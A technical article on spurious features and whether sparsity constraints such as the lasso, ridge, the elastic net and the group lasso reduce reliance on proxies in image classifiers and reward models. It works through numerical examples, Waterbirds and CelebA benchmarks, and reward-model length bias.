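# Sparsity constraints as a defence against reliance on spurious features in classifiers and reward models

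## Spurious features, sparse models and how reliance is measured

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but not in some other setting where people use the model. Models readily pick up such features because training favours anything that lowers error on the training data. One proposed defence is sparsity, a limit on how many features or parameters a model may use. A model limited to a few features may leave out the spurious ones, and a person can inspect the few that remain.

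The best-known test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues deliberately built with a spurious feature for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) were placed on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of the 4,795 training images right but misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land.

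The same paper's second task comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the spurious correlation occurs naturally. The classifier must tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

The counterpart in text involves a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers use that number to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. They train the reward model itself on pairs: someone compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers response a to response b:

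P(a over b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

The predicted probability that a is preferred to b depends only on the gap R(a) − R(b). A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log P(chosen over rejected) averaged over the pairs. The reward model can widen the gap and lower the loss by using any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not that feature made the response better.

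Length is a familiar example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human preferences between long answers to open questions. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, although the annotators had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. Newer reward models do not always err in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that an older one still scored wordy answers too high, while several newer ones scored them too low.

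### Terms

A scoring function gives each input, or each input together with a candidate output, a number on which a prediction or a choice depends. The bird classifier is one (it computes a score per class, and the highest wins) and so is the reward model. A feature is a measurable property of the input that the scoring function weighs. Some features come from people, who write them by hand; others come out of training. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

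score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is the value of feature j for the input x and wⱼ is its weight. The last layer of a deep classifier usually has this form too, with learned features in place of handwritten ones.

A core feature is one whose relation to the right answer holds wherever people will use the model, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature, or proxy, predicts the answer in the training data but not in some setting that matters. Proxies in text can be simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style features by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. A subpopulation is a set of examples that share both a label and a value of the proxy. Waterbirds has four subpopulations, one for each combination of bird type and background.

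Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the setting, and length is hard to classify. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer can be more informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two corrections for length reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

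Reliance is how much the score changes, or how far accuracy falls, when someone alters the proxy or breaks its link to the answer. A proxy can be in the data without any model relying on it, and a model can rely on it mildly without much harm. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful only when it triggers the prediction by itself. Their example is a bird feeder, which several image classifiers label "hummingbird" even when the picture contains no hummingbird. They point out that people also use context to become more confident in a judgement.

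### What held-out accuracy misses

The usual way to check a model is to hold out a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out part. But the held-out data has the same correlations as the training data. If 95% of waterbirds are on water in the training data, about 95% are on water in the held-out data too, so the background still predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a shortcut as a feature that does well on the training set and on a test set from the same distribution, but generalises poorly elsewhere.

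A held-out set does contain the exceptions, but too few to change average accuracy much. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 training images. If a model misclassifies 40% of such images, its overall accuracy on a test set with the same proportions falls by less than half a percentage point, which is about the size of difference that people attribute to a lucky training run.

A further difficulty is underspecification, which means that the training data and objective often allow several solutions with about equal accuracy on held-out data, and accidents of training determine which one the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that fine-tuned five pretrained versions of a language model 20 times each, with different random seeds. It concludes that shortcut learning does not follow from the architecture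 and can be a symptom of this ambiguity. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately creates this situation by training sets of models that have similar accuracy on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data, so held-out accuracy would not help someone choose among them.

A network can learn to rely on a proxy that appears in very few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small artificial pattern to a few training images from one class, such as the digit zero. With one of their patterns, one to three altered images in a training set of 50,000 or more were enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class. Accuracy on normal test images hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they added the pattern to those images.

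### Three ways to measure reliance

The most common measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any subpopulation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, lists it ahead of alternatives such as the plain average over subpopulations. On Waterbirds, standard training reaches 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst subpopulation. Computing worst-group accuracy requires a label for the proxy on every test image, and enough images in the small subpopulations for a stable estimate. For that reason, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between land and water in the validation and test sets. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier in a real project, where the validation data would usually come from the same skewed pool as the training data.

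A low worst-group score does not always mean that a model relies on the proxy, though. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) note in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that real subpopulations differ in other ways; one may have more wrong labels than another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to isolate the part of the difficulty that comes from the proxy. They trained each model twice, once normally and once with extra weight on the small subpopulations, and took the ratio of how well the two versions fit the worst subpopulation. The log of that ratio was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. For NICO++, another image benchmark, it was −0.47, so most of the difficulty there comes from something else. This may be why methods rank differently across benchmarks. The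 method with the best published score on Waterbirds had the second-worst on NICO++.

A good score on Waterbirds or CelebA, both still in regular use in late 2025, can be fragile even to changes within the dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority subpopulation, for example its mix of bird species, and most of the established methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

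A more direct approach is to change only the proxy in the input and record how the score changes. Yang and colleagues add their pattern to each test image and measure the share of images for which the predicted probability of the target class rises by more than one divided by the number of classes (0.1 for ten digits). Neuhaus and colleagues instead collect real photographs that contain the proxy but not the object.

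With text, it is hard to change a spurious feature without also changing whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics questions, where padding a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. For each question, they had a language model produce an incorrect answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. A reward model unaffected by length should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but all five models showed a gap between the two rates.

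A language model that rewrites a text to change one property tends to change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to rewrite one so that it began with a consonant. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it, but the rewriter had also corrected the typing errors without being asked. Their method therefore rewrites the text a second time to restore the original property, and compares the two rewrites. In this example both are free of typing errors and score −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappears. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the property under study.

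Their results also bear on the length example. For the reward models they examined, simply comparing long and short responses gave a much larger length effect than the double rewrite did, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They did not test the WebGPT model, so its correlation of 0.72 remains only a correlation, and is weaker evidence of reliance on length than it looks.

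The remaining measure changes the test set, using unedited examples in which the proxy's usual link to the answer is absent or reversed. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a set for reward models from real human votes. It samples 1,000 pairs in which the losing response is at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and has at least as much formatting. A rule that always picked the longer response would score zero. In simulations, researchers can also vary the strength of the correlation or replace the proxy with noise, as Sagawa and colleagues did in their 2020 study to confirm that errors on small subpopulations came from the spurious features.

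A test set from a different source is not enough to detect reliance on shortcuts, because it may contain the same shortcuts as the training data, and a model could do well by using them. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined question-answering datasets that researchers use as outside tests for models trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. Several contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. Models trained on two of them, TriviaQA and SearchQA, lost about five times as much accuracy as a model trained on SQuAD when the shortcuts were unavailable.

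All of these measures are limited to proxies that somebody already suspects, because somebody has to label the proxy, edit it or build a test set around it.

### Why fewer features might help

The argument for sparsity rests on two claims that need different evidence. One is that sparsity removes proxies. In a weighted sum, altering a feature with a weight of zero cannot change the score. If a model may keep only 20 features out of 10,000, it will presumably drop most proxies. A fall in reliance, by one of the measures above, would support this claim.

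The other claim is that sparsity exposes proxies. A person can read a list of 20 weights and notice that one of them is for the colour of the background, but checking 10,000 weights this way is impractical. Sparsity could help in this way even if it removes no proxies itself, because a person who finds one can take it out or collect better data. Evidence for this claim would be people finding proxies that they did not already know about.

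Neuhaus and colleagues give some idea of how useful a short list is. The network they studied has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, too many to inspect for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large image dataset. They used a statistical method, rather than a constraint on the network, to select ten combinations of units per class, and showed these to a human reviewer. The review took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours in total. After a second reviewer's check, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes. They also mention earlier work that used a sparsity penalty to make a model easier to interpret and then looked for spurious features in it.

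Limiting the number of features may not remove the spurious ones, because the limit does not distinguish proxies from core features. Which features are kept usually depends on the training data, where the proxy looks useful. Dropping one proxy may not be enough either, because others can carry the same information. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models rely on several correlated proxies, and correcting for length is most likely to shift that reliance to flattery of the user or a confident tone.

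### What the limit applies to

"Sparse" refers to several different restrictions. "Sparse reward" in reinforcement learning is a different idea, meaning a reward that seldom arrives. The numbers in these examples are illustrative.

| Cap on | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Features with a nonzero weight anywhere in the model | A spam filter that uses 50 words out of 20,000 and gives the rest a weight of zero |
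| Activations | Features that are nonzero for any one input | A model with 16,000 learned features, at most 32 of them active for a given sentence |
| Feature groups | Sets of features that stay or go together | A parser with at most 10 templates, each of which generates thousands of features |
| Network parameters | Connections or units inside a neural network | An image classifier that keeps 10% of its connections |

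A model can satisfy a sparsity constraint and still rely on spurious features. Under a cap on activations, a "water in the background" feature can be one of the 32 active features for every picture of a lake, without any feature being removed from the model as a whole. A cap on feature groups removes a proxy only if it removes the whole group, including any core features in it. A cap on network parameters limits the number of connections, and a background detector may need only a few.

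Sparsity constraints also differ in how easily a person can inspect the resulting model. A cap on the number of nonzero weights leaves one list to check, while a cap on activations leaves a short list for each input but a very long one for the whole model. A pruned network may still have millions of connections, and a person would learn almost nothing from reading them about which properties of the image the classifier uses.

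## When a limit on features drops a proxy and when it keeps it

A cap on weights is easiest to study in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of features. The standard methods for choosing a few features out of many are all based on how much each feature helps predict the label in the training data. They therefore tend to keep a proxy that predicts the label better there than the core features do, and to drop one that predicts it worse.

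### How the standard methods choose

Best-subset selection imposes a budget directly. For a budget of k features, it finds the weights that

minimise: average of (y − score(x))², with at most k nonzero weights

where y is the label, written as a number. The search is expensive, because there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 10,000. As Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, point out, the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time. In practice people add features greedily, one after another, or use the lasso.

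The lasso replaces the budget with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

minimise: ½ × average of (y − score(x))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the weight is, so a feature gets a nonzero weight only if using it a little reduces the error term by more than λ per unit. Ridge regression, also called L2 regularisation, penalises the squares of the weights instead. The square of a tiny weight is negligible, so ridge shrinks weights but does not set them to zero.

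The lasso has a simple solution when the features are uncorrelated with each other and all variables are standardised, meaning that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If rⱼ is the correlation between feature j and the label in the training data, then

wⱼ = sign(rⱼ) × max(|rⱼ| − λ, 0)

This operation is soft-thresholding. With λ = 0.3, features whose correlations with the label are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Best-subset selection with a budget of two would keep the same two features but leave their weights at 0.8 and 0.6. (Some papers omit the ½ from the lasso objective, and their formula then subtracts λ/2.)

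When features are correlated, a feature's selection depends on how much it adds to the others in the model, which is also measured entirely from the training data. The formulas don't represent whether a feature's relation to the label will hold elsewhere. If a bird's shape and the water behind it had the same correlations in training, all three procedures would treat them identically. Outside information can be added, but someone has to supply it. Huang and colleagues describe a version of sparsity in which each feature has its own penalty, lower for features that are likely to matter, and some later methods derive such preferences from labelled subpopulations.

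### One core feature and one proxy

Suppose a model predicts a label from two features, and all three variables are standardised. The core feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and the proxy has a correlation of 0.8. Their correlation with each other is 0.48, which is 0.6 × 0.8, so they are related only through the label. A model that always predicted the average label would have a squared error of 1.

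Without any penalty, the best weights are

core: (0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.28

proxy: (0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.67

and the squared error in training is 0.30. Best-subset selection with a budget of one keeps the proxy, because the proxy alone gives an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the core feature alone gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

The lasso also selects only the proxy over a wide range of penalties. When only the proxy is in the model, its weight is 0.8 − λ, and the core feature's correlation with the unexplained part of the label is 0.6 − 0.48(0.8 − λ). The core feature stays out as long as this correlation is no greater than λ, which requires λ to be at least 0.216/0.52, or about 0.42. At λ = 0.8 the proxy drops out too, leaving no features. No penalty keeps the core feature in the model without the proxy.

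If the proxy's correlations change sign in a new setting, to −0.8 with the label and −0.48 with the core feature, the dense model, which uses both features, has an error of 2.07. The sparse model, which uses only the proxy and is refitted without the penalty so that its weight is 0.8, has an error of 1 + 2 × 0.8² + 0.8² = 2.92. The core feature alone still gives 0.64. The sparse model did slightly worse than the dense one in training and does much worse after the reversal. The order is the same if the proxy's correlations fall to zero, when the errors are 1.18 for the dense model, 1.64 for the proxy alone and 0.64 for the core feature alone.

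The lasso's shrinkage complicates the comparison unless the weights are refitted. At λ = 0.42 the proxy's weight is only 0.38, and the error after the reversal is 1.75, lower than the dense model's 2.07 because the predictions are smaller. Multiplying both of the dense model's weights by 0.42 gives it the same training error as this lasso model, 0.54, but an error of 1.36 after the reversal, so the model with both features is safer at equal training error.

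Swapping the two correlations produces the opposite result. If the core feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the proxy 0.6, the same procedure with the same penalties, from about 0.42 to 0.8, removes the proxy and keeps the core feature. Training error rises from 0.30 to 0.36, but the error after the proxy reverses falls from 0.61 to 0.36.

How often real problems resemble the second case is an empirical question. Benchmarks for spurious correlation tend to resemble the first because their designers make the proxy strong. In Waterbirds, a model limited to one feature would select a core feature over the background only if that feature agreed with the label in more than about 95% of training images.

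### Many weak core features

Core information may also come in many small pieces. Suppose there are ten core features, each with a correlation of 0.4 with the label, and one proxy with a correlation of 0.7. All eleven are related to each other only through the label. For any set of such features, the smallest possible training error is

1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of r²/(1 − r²) over the features in the set

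Each core feature adds 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 to S, and the proxy adds 0.49/0.51 = 0.96, slightly more than five core features together. A model with only core features therefore needs six of them to beat a model with only the proxy. With five, its error is 0.512, compared with 0.510 for the proxy model.

Best-subset selection includes the proxy at every budget from one feature to eleven because the proxy adds the most to S. The lasso keeps only the proxy for penalties between 0.28 and 0.7, and adds all ten core features together below 0.28. Neither method produces the model with ten core features and no proxy, although that model's training error is only 0.34, compared with 0.26 for all eleven features.

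| Case | Features in the model | Training error | Error after the proxy reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 0.6, proxy 0.8 | Both | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| | Proxy only | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| | Core only | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Core 0.8, proxy 0.6 | Both | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| | Core only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| | Proxy only | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| Ten core at 0.4, proxy 0.7 | Proxy only | 0.51 | 2.47 |
| | Proxy and five core | 0.34 | 1.23 |
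| | All eleven | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| | Ten core only | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In this last case, a tighter budget increases reliance on the proxy. Cutting the model from eleven features to one raises the error after the reversal from 0.76 to 2.47, because each core feature removed had been reducing the model's reliance on the proxy. The quality of a written answer may have this structure, with many small signs of a good answer and a single easily measured proxy, such as length.

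Statisticians noticed early that feature selection can do badly when many features each contribute a little. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996), in which Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso, discusses Leo Breiman's earlier method, the garotte, which also sets some weights to zero. In Breiman's simulations, the garotte was competitive with ridge regression except when the true model had many small nonzero weights. Those simulations measured ordinary prediction error and included no spurious features.

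### What lasso theory guarantees

There is a well-known theorem about when the lasso finds the right features, and it can sound like a guarantee against proxies. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, assumed that a linear formula with random noise generates the labels, and that some of the weights in the formula are exactly zero. They asked when the lasso would find out which ones. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition. Let C₁₁ be the matrix of correlations among the relevant features, C₂₁ the correlations of the irrelevant features with the relevant ones, and β₁ the true nonzero weights. The condition is that every entry of

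C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)

lies strictly between −1 and 1. In words, take an irrelevant feature, find the best linear prediction of it from the relevant features, and add up the coefficients, changing the sign of any that belongs to a relevant feature with a negative weight. The total must be less than 1 in absolute size.

If the totals stay below 1 by some fixed margin, and the penalty grows at a suitable rate with the number of examples, the probability that the lasso identifies the relevant features and the signs of their weights approaches 1. If the condition fails, no choice of penalty makes the lasso do this reliably, however much data there is. Both results assume a fixed number of features. Zhao and Yu extended the first to cases with far more features than examples, under further assumptions about the noise and the size of the weights.

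The guarantee can apply to a proxy. Suppose the label depends only on a core feature plus noise, and its correlation with that feature is 0.8. The proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the core feature, and so 0.4 with the label. It adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. The total in the irrepresentable condition is 0.5, so the lasso leaves the proxy out at every penalty above zero.

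A proxy that summarises several core features is harder to exclude. Suppose the label is the sum of two uncorrelated core features, each with a weight of 0.5, plus noise, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with each feature. The proxy again adds no information beyond the core features, but the total is now 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. The proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, compared with 0.5 for each core feature, so it enters the model first. It keeps a nonzero weight at every penalty between 0 and 0.6.

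Even when the condition holds, the theorem is about the features with nonzero weights in the formula that generated the training data, and those features' relation to the label may not last. In the first worked example, the best formula for the training data gives the proxy a weight of 0.67. The proxy is therefore part of the true model in Zhao and Yu's sense, and a method that recovers that model perfectly will include it.

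A proxy probably often carries information about the label that the measured core features lack, because a model seldom measures the core feature perfectly. For example, a classifier that makes some errors in detecting a bird's shape can correct a few of them by using the background, as long as the background still matches the label. In such cases, more training data will only make the estimate of the proxy's weight more precise.

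### Choosing among correlated features

Correlation between features also makes the selection unstable. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, describe how the lasso tends to keep only one of a group of highly correlated features, more or less arbitrarily. If two features are identical in the training data, the lasso's objective has the same value for any split of the weight between them. Zou and Hastie call best-subset selection "extremely variable", since it either includes or excludes each feature and a small change in the data can change the selected set.

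If a core feature and a proxy are nearly interchangeable in training, a slight change in the training sample may determine which one the model uses. This instability also makes a short list of features less useful to someone looking for proxies, because a close substitute may replace any proxy they delete.

Zou and Hastie's remedy was the elastic net, which adds the ridge penalty to the lasso penalty:

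penalty = λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + λ₂(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The absolute-value penalty still sets some weights to zero. The squared penalty is smaller when two similar features share the weight than when one has it all, since 0.4² + 0.4² is half of 0.8², so identical features receive identical weights. For two standardised features whose correlation is ρ and whose weights have the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the gap between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the labels, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. (Their full method then rescales the weights to undo some of the shrinkage.) They wanted whole groups of related genes to enter the model together, in datasets with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples. The lasso can't do that, and it can never keep more features than there are samples.

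The elastic net can be a hedge when a core feature and a proxy are identical in training, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the proxy later reverses. Ignoring the shrinkage in both methods, a lasso model has an error of 0.36 if it happened to keep the core feature and 2.92 if it happened to keep the proxy, which averages 1.64 if the two outcomes are equally likely. The elastic net divides the weight evenly between the features, so after the reversal their contributions cancel and the model always predicts the average label, with an error of 1.00. It still keeps the proxy, but a reader can see the proxy in its longer list of features.

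### The case for using more features

The elastic net's hedge is a small example of the opposite approach, which is to spread the weight over as many predictive features as possible. Part of the argument for this approach is that it makes a bad outcome less likely, although it doesn't improve the average. Suppose that proxies together contribute one unit to a score, and that each has a 10% chance of reversing in a new setting. With a single proxy, the contribution has a 10% chance of turning negative. With ten equally weighted proxies that reverse independently, the total turns negative only if six or more reverse, which has a chance of about 1 in 7,000. The average contribution is 0.8 in both cases.

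The other part of the argument is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn easy patterns in preference to harder ones. Researchers often use it to explain shortcuts, since a blue background is easier to learn than the shape of a boat. There is no agreed definition of "easy". *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) lists several definitions, including the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature and the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes.

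Their own explanation depends on how a feature varies across the training images. The pixels of a background tend to change together, so most of their variation lies along a few directions, and a model can learn such a pattern easily. To test this, they trained linear regression on pictures of boats and trucks after altering the backgrounds to spread the variation over more directions. The more they spread it, the less the model relied on the background. Their theory covers linear regression and a simplified kind of network, so it only partly explains what happens in deep networks.

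Sometimes a few features, such as an easy proxy, reduce the training loss so far that a network never learns the other useful ones. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A tighter limit on features seems to be the wrong remedy for it, so some methods try to make the network learn more of the useful features instead.

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, tested two such methods on networks that learn a sequence of tasks. He turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into a two-class problem, roughly vehicles versus animals. He then added a coloured 2 × 2 pixel square to the training images, with one colour per class and new colours for each of ten tasks. When every training image had a square, a network trained on one task was almost perfect on images with squares but close to chance on images without them.

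The simpler of the two methods was dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Lesort tried shares of 25%, 50% and 75% just before the last layer, and none helped. The other method was spectral decoupling, an existing penalty designed to counter gradient starvation. When every image had a square, spectral decoupling did clearly better than rehearsal, the standard method, which replays stored examples from earlier tasks. But average accuracy stayed below 70% for all methods, while a network trained on the same images without squares reached 96.73%. When 75% or fewer of the images had squares, rehearsal and plain training did best.

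This is weak evidence for using more features. The advantage appeared only in the extreme setting, which Lesort considers rare, and the results varied a lot between runs. Two methods based on other ideas also beat rehearsal in that setting, so the gain may have had little to do with the number of features.

Spreading the weight also fails when proxies reverse together. If all ten proxies in the calculation above share a cause and reverse together, the chance of a negative contribution returns to 10%. Length and formatting in chatbot answers could do this, because answers with headings and lists are usually longer. If most of the features that training adds are further proxies, the model's total reliance on proxies can grow. The strategy is most likely to work when core information is spread over many weak features, as in the example with eleven.

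### Shrinking weights without removing any

Ridge regression spreads weight in this way, and developers of neural networks routinely use a closely related method, weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli showed that shrinking every weight can make a proxy more influential.

They studied linear regression with many features, half of them core and half spurious, and labels that depend only on the core half plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious half, they replaced the core part of each input with the core part of an unrelated example, for instance by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background. If the model's output still varies with the original label, "boat", the model must be relying on the background.

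Without a penalty, reliance is zero on average because the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error from label noise, which is unrelated to the spurious features. A small ridge penalty increases reliance, but a very large one brings it back towards zero by shrinking all the model's outputs.

The two-feature example from the discussion of lasso theory shows why. The core feature had a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the proxy had a correlation of 0.5 with the core feature but added no further information about the label. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.8 and 0. Adding the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error changes these to 0.37 and 0.11. Squared penalties favour several moderate weights over one large weight, so some of the core feature's weight moves to the correlated proxy. The lasso leaves the proxy's weight at zero in the same example.

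A developer can't detect this from held-out accuracy. Bombari and Mondelli proved that at the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data, reliance is still increasing with the penalty. The proof requires enough examples relative to the number of features, and core features that are uncorrelated with one another. Their experiments with coloured handwritten digits showed the same pattern, although the digits don't fit all the assumptions. They also proved that a simplified wide network, in which training changes only the last layer, behaves like linear regression with a built-in ridge penalty, even when the developer sets the penalty to zero. This may help explain why an ordinary two-layer network in their experiments relied on the spurious feature with almost no explicit penalty.

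This result depends on the proxy adding no information about the label. In the first worked example it does add some, and the same ridge penalty lowers the core feature's weight from 0.28 to 0.22 and the proxy's from 0.67 to 0.35. The core feature's share of the total weight therefore rises from 30% to 38%. Ridge makes the weights more even in both examples, which helps when the proxy starts with the larger weight and hurts when it starts with none.

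In an older experiment on text, the strength of the ridge penalty made little difference. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, trained simple classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones by the words they contain. In reviews of Kindle books, "free" got a strongly negative weight because it appeared often in complaints such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". They measured reliance on such words with reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. A classifier that relies on the words left unchanged will get many of these wrong. With the default penalty, accuracy was 88.8% on the original Kindle reviews and 51.4% on the edited versions.

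Wang and Culotta tried five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 10,000. On each of three datasets, the best setting improved accuracy on edited reviews by at most two percentage points over the default. With about 500 edited Kindle reviews, a difference that small could be chance. The strongest penalty did worst on all three datasets, and on Kindle it reduced accuracy on edited reviews to 40.8%. They concluded that many spurious words are too closely correlated with the label for regularisation to reduce their influence enough. Adding training examples worked much better. They made these by swapping opinion words for their opposites, using a human-compiled list, and reversing the labels. Accuracy on the edited Kindle reviews rose to 72.0%, though accuracy on the originals fell to 75.2%.

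Weight decay reduces reliance on a proxy that occurs in only a few training examples. Yang and colleagues studied networks that learned an artificial pattern from a handful of altered images. A well-chosen amount of weight decay weakened the association and improved accuracy on test images with the pattern, with little loss on normal ones, but no amount they tried removed the association completely. They argue that the penalty discourages features that appear in few examples, because such features can reduce the average training error only slightly. This argument doesn't apply to a common word like "free", which appears in many examples.

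## Feature groups and budgets in structured prediction

The lasso penalises each feature separately, but features often come in families. A program that labels the words of a sentence may have one feature for "the current word is *bank*" and a similar one for every other word in its training data. Group methods keep or drop a whole family at once. Researchers have applied them to taggers and parsers with millions of features, where a limit on the number of families is easier to choose and interpret than a limit on single features. Whether limiting families also removes proxies better depends mostly on how the developer groups the features.

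### Features made from templates

Structured prediction means predicting an output with many connected parts, such as a label for every word in a sentence. The scoring function takes the input x and a candidate output y, and the program chooses the candidate with the highest score. The score is still a weighted sum of features, but each feature now depends on both x and y.

One example is text chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases by giving each word one of 22 labels. A 20-word sentence can be labelled in about 7 × 10²⁶ ways, but a program can find the best labelling without trying them all, because each feature depends on only one label or two neighbouring labels. Another example is dependency parsing, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "John hit the ball with the bat", the head of "ball" is "hit". In the simplest parsers, each feature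 depends on one link, and the score of a tree is the sum of the scores of its links.

Developers generate these features from templates, which a program fills in from the training data. *Multiple Template Learning for Structured Prediction* (Mao and Tsang, 2011) gives the example of a parsing template for the two words joined by a link. One of its features is 1 if the words are "hit" and "ball" and 0 otherwise, and the same template produces a feature for every other pair.

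A few templates can produce a very large model. In *Structured Sparsity in Structured Prediction*, Martins, Smith and colleagues (2011) used 96 templates for chunking and obtained 5.3 million features from 8,936 training sentences. The templates covered nearby words, their parts of speech and their shapes. A word's shape records its character types, so "Confidence" becomes "Aa".

Limiting templates also saves more computation than limiting features. If a lasso model keeps a few features from every template, the program still has to fill in every template for each new sentence. It can skip a template only when all of that template's features have zero weight.

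### The group lasso

The group lasso applies the lasso's idea to groups:

penalty = d₁‖u₁‖ + d₂‖u₂‖ + … + d_M‖u_M‖

Here u_m is the list of weights in group m, and ‖u_m‖ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The developer sets d_m, the penalty factor for group m. If every group contains a single feature and all the penalty factors are equal, the penalty is the ordinary lasso penalty. A single group containing all the features gives the same models as ridge regression, at a different penalty strength.

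Starting to use a group raises the penalty more than using more of it. Suppose a group has a penalty coefficient of 1. If all its weights are zero, raising one to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the group's norm is already 1, raising another weight from zero to 0.1 increases the norm to about 1.005, adding only about 0.005 to the penalty. Vieira, Cotterell and Eisner (2016), in *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Tagging with Variable-Order CRFs and Structured Sparsity*, describe this as an "initial inertia" that the first nonzero weight overcomes.

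When features are penalised by group, a weak proxy that the lasso would leave out can enter the model with little added penalty if it shares a group with useful core features. *Gradient Boosted Feature Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) takes the idea further with decision trees. Once a tree has used one feature from a group, using the others adds no penalty. On colon tissue data with gene measurements in nine groups, the resulting classifier used only one group and matched the best accuracy of the competing methods.

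To train with the group-lasso penalty, a program can alternate ordinary updates with a proximal step, which shrinks each group by a threshold proportional to its price:

- If ‖u_m‖ is at or below the threshold, set every weight in the group to zero.
- Otherwise, multiply every weight in the group by (‖u_m‖ − threshold) / ‖u_m‖.

For example, a group with weights of 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. A threshold of 2 reduces the norm to 3 by multiplying both weights by 0.6, which gives 1.8 and 2.4. A threshold of 5 or more sets both weights to zero, which removes the group. This is soft-thresholding applied to the norm of a group instead of the size of a single weight.

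Groups can overlap, which lets a developer make one template depend on another. In the coarse-to-fine version that Martins and colleagues describe, a template's group contains its own features and those of every finer template that builds on it. For example, the group for "part of speech of the current word" would also contain the features for "parts of speech of the current and next words". Deleting that group removes both templates, so the finer one can't remain without the coarser one.

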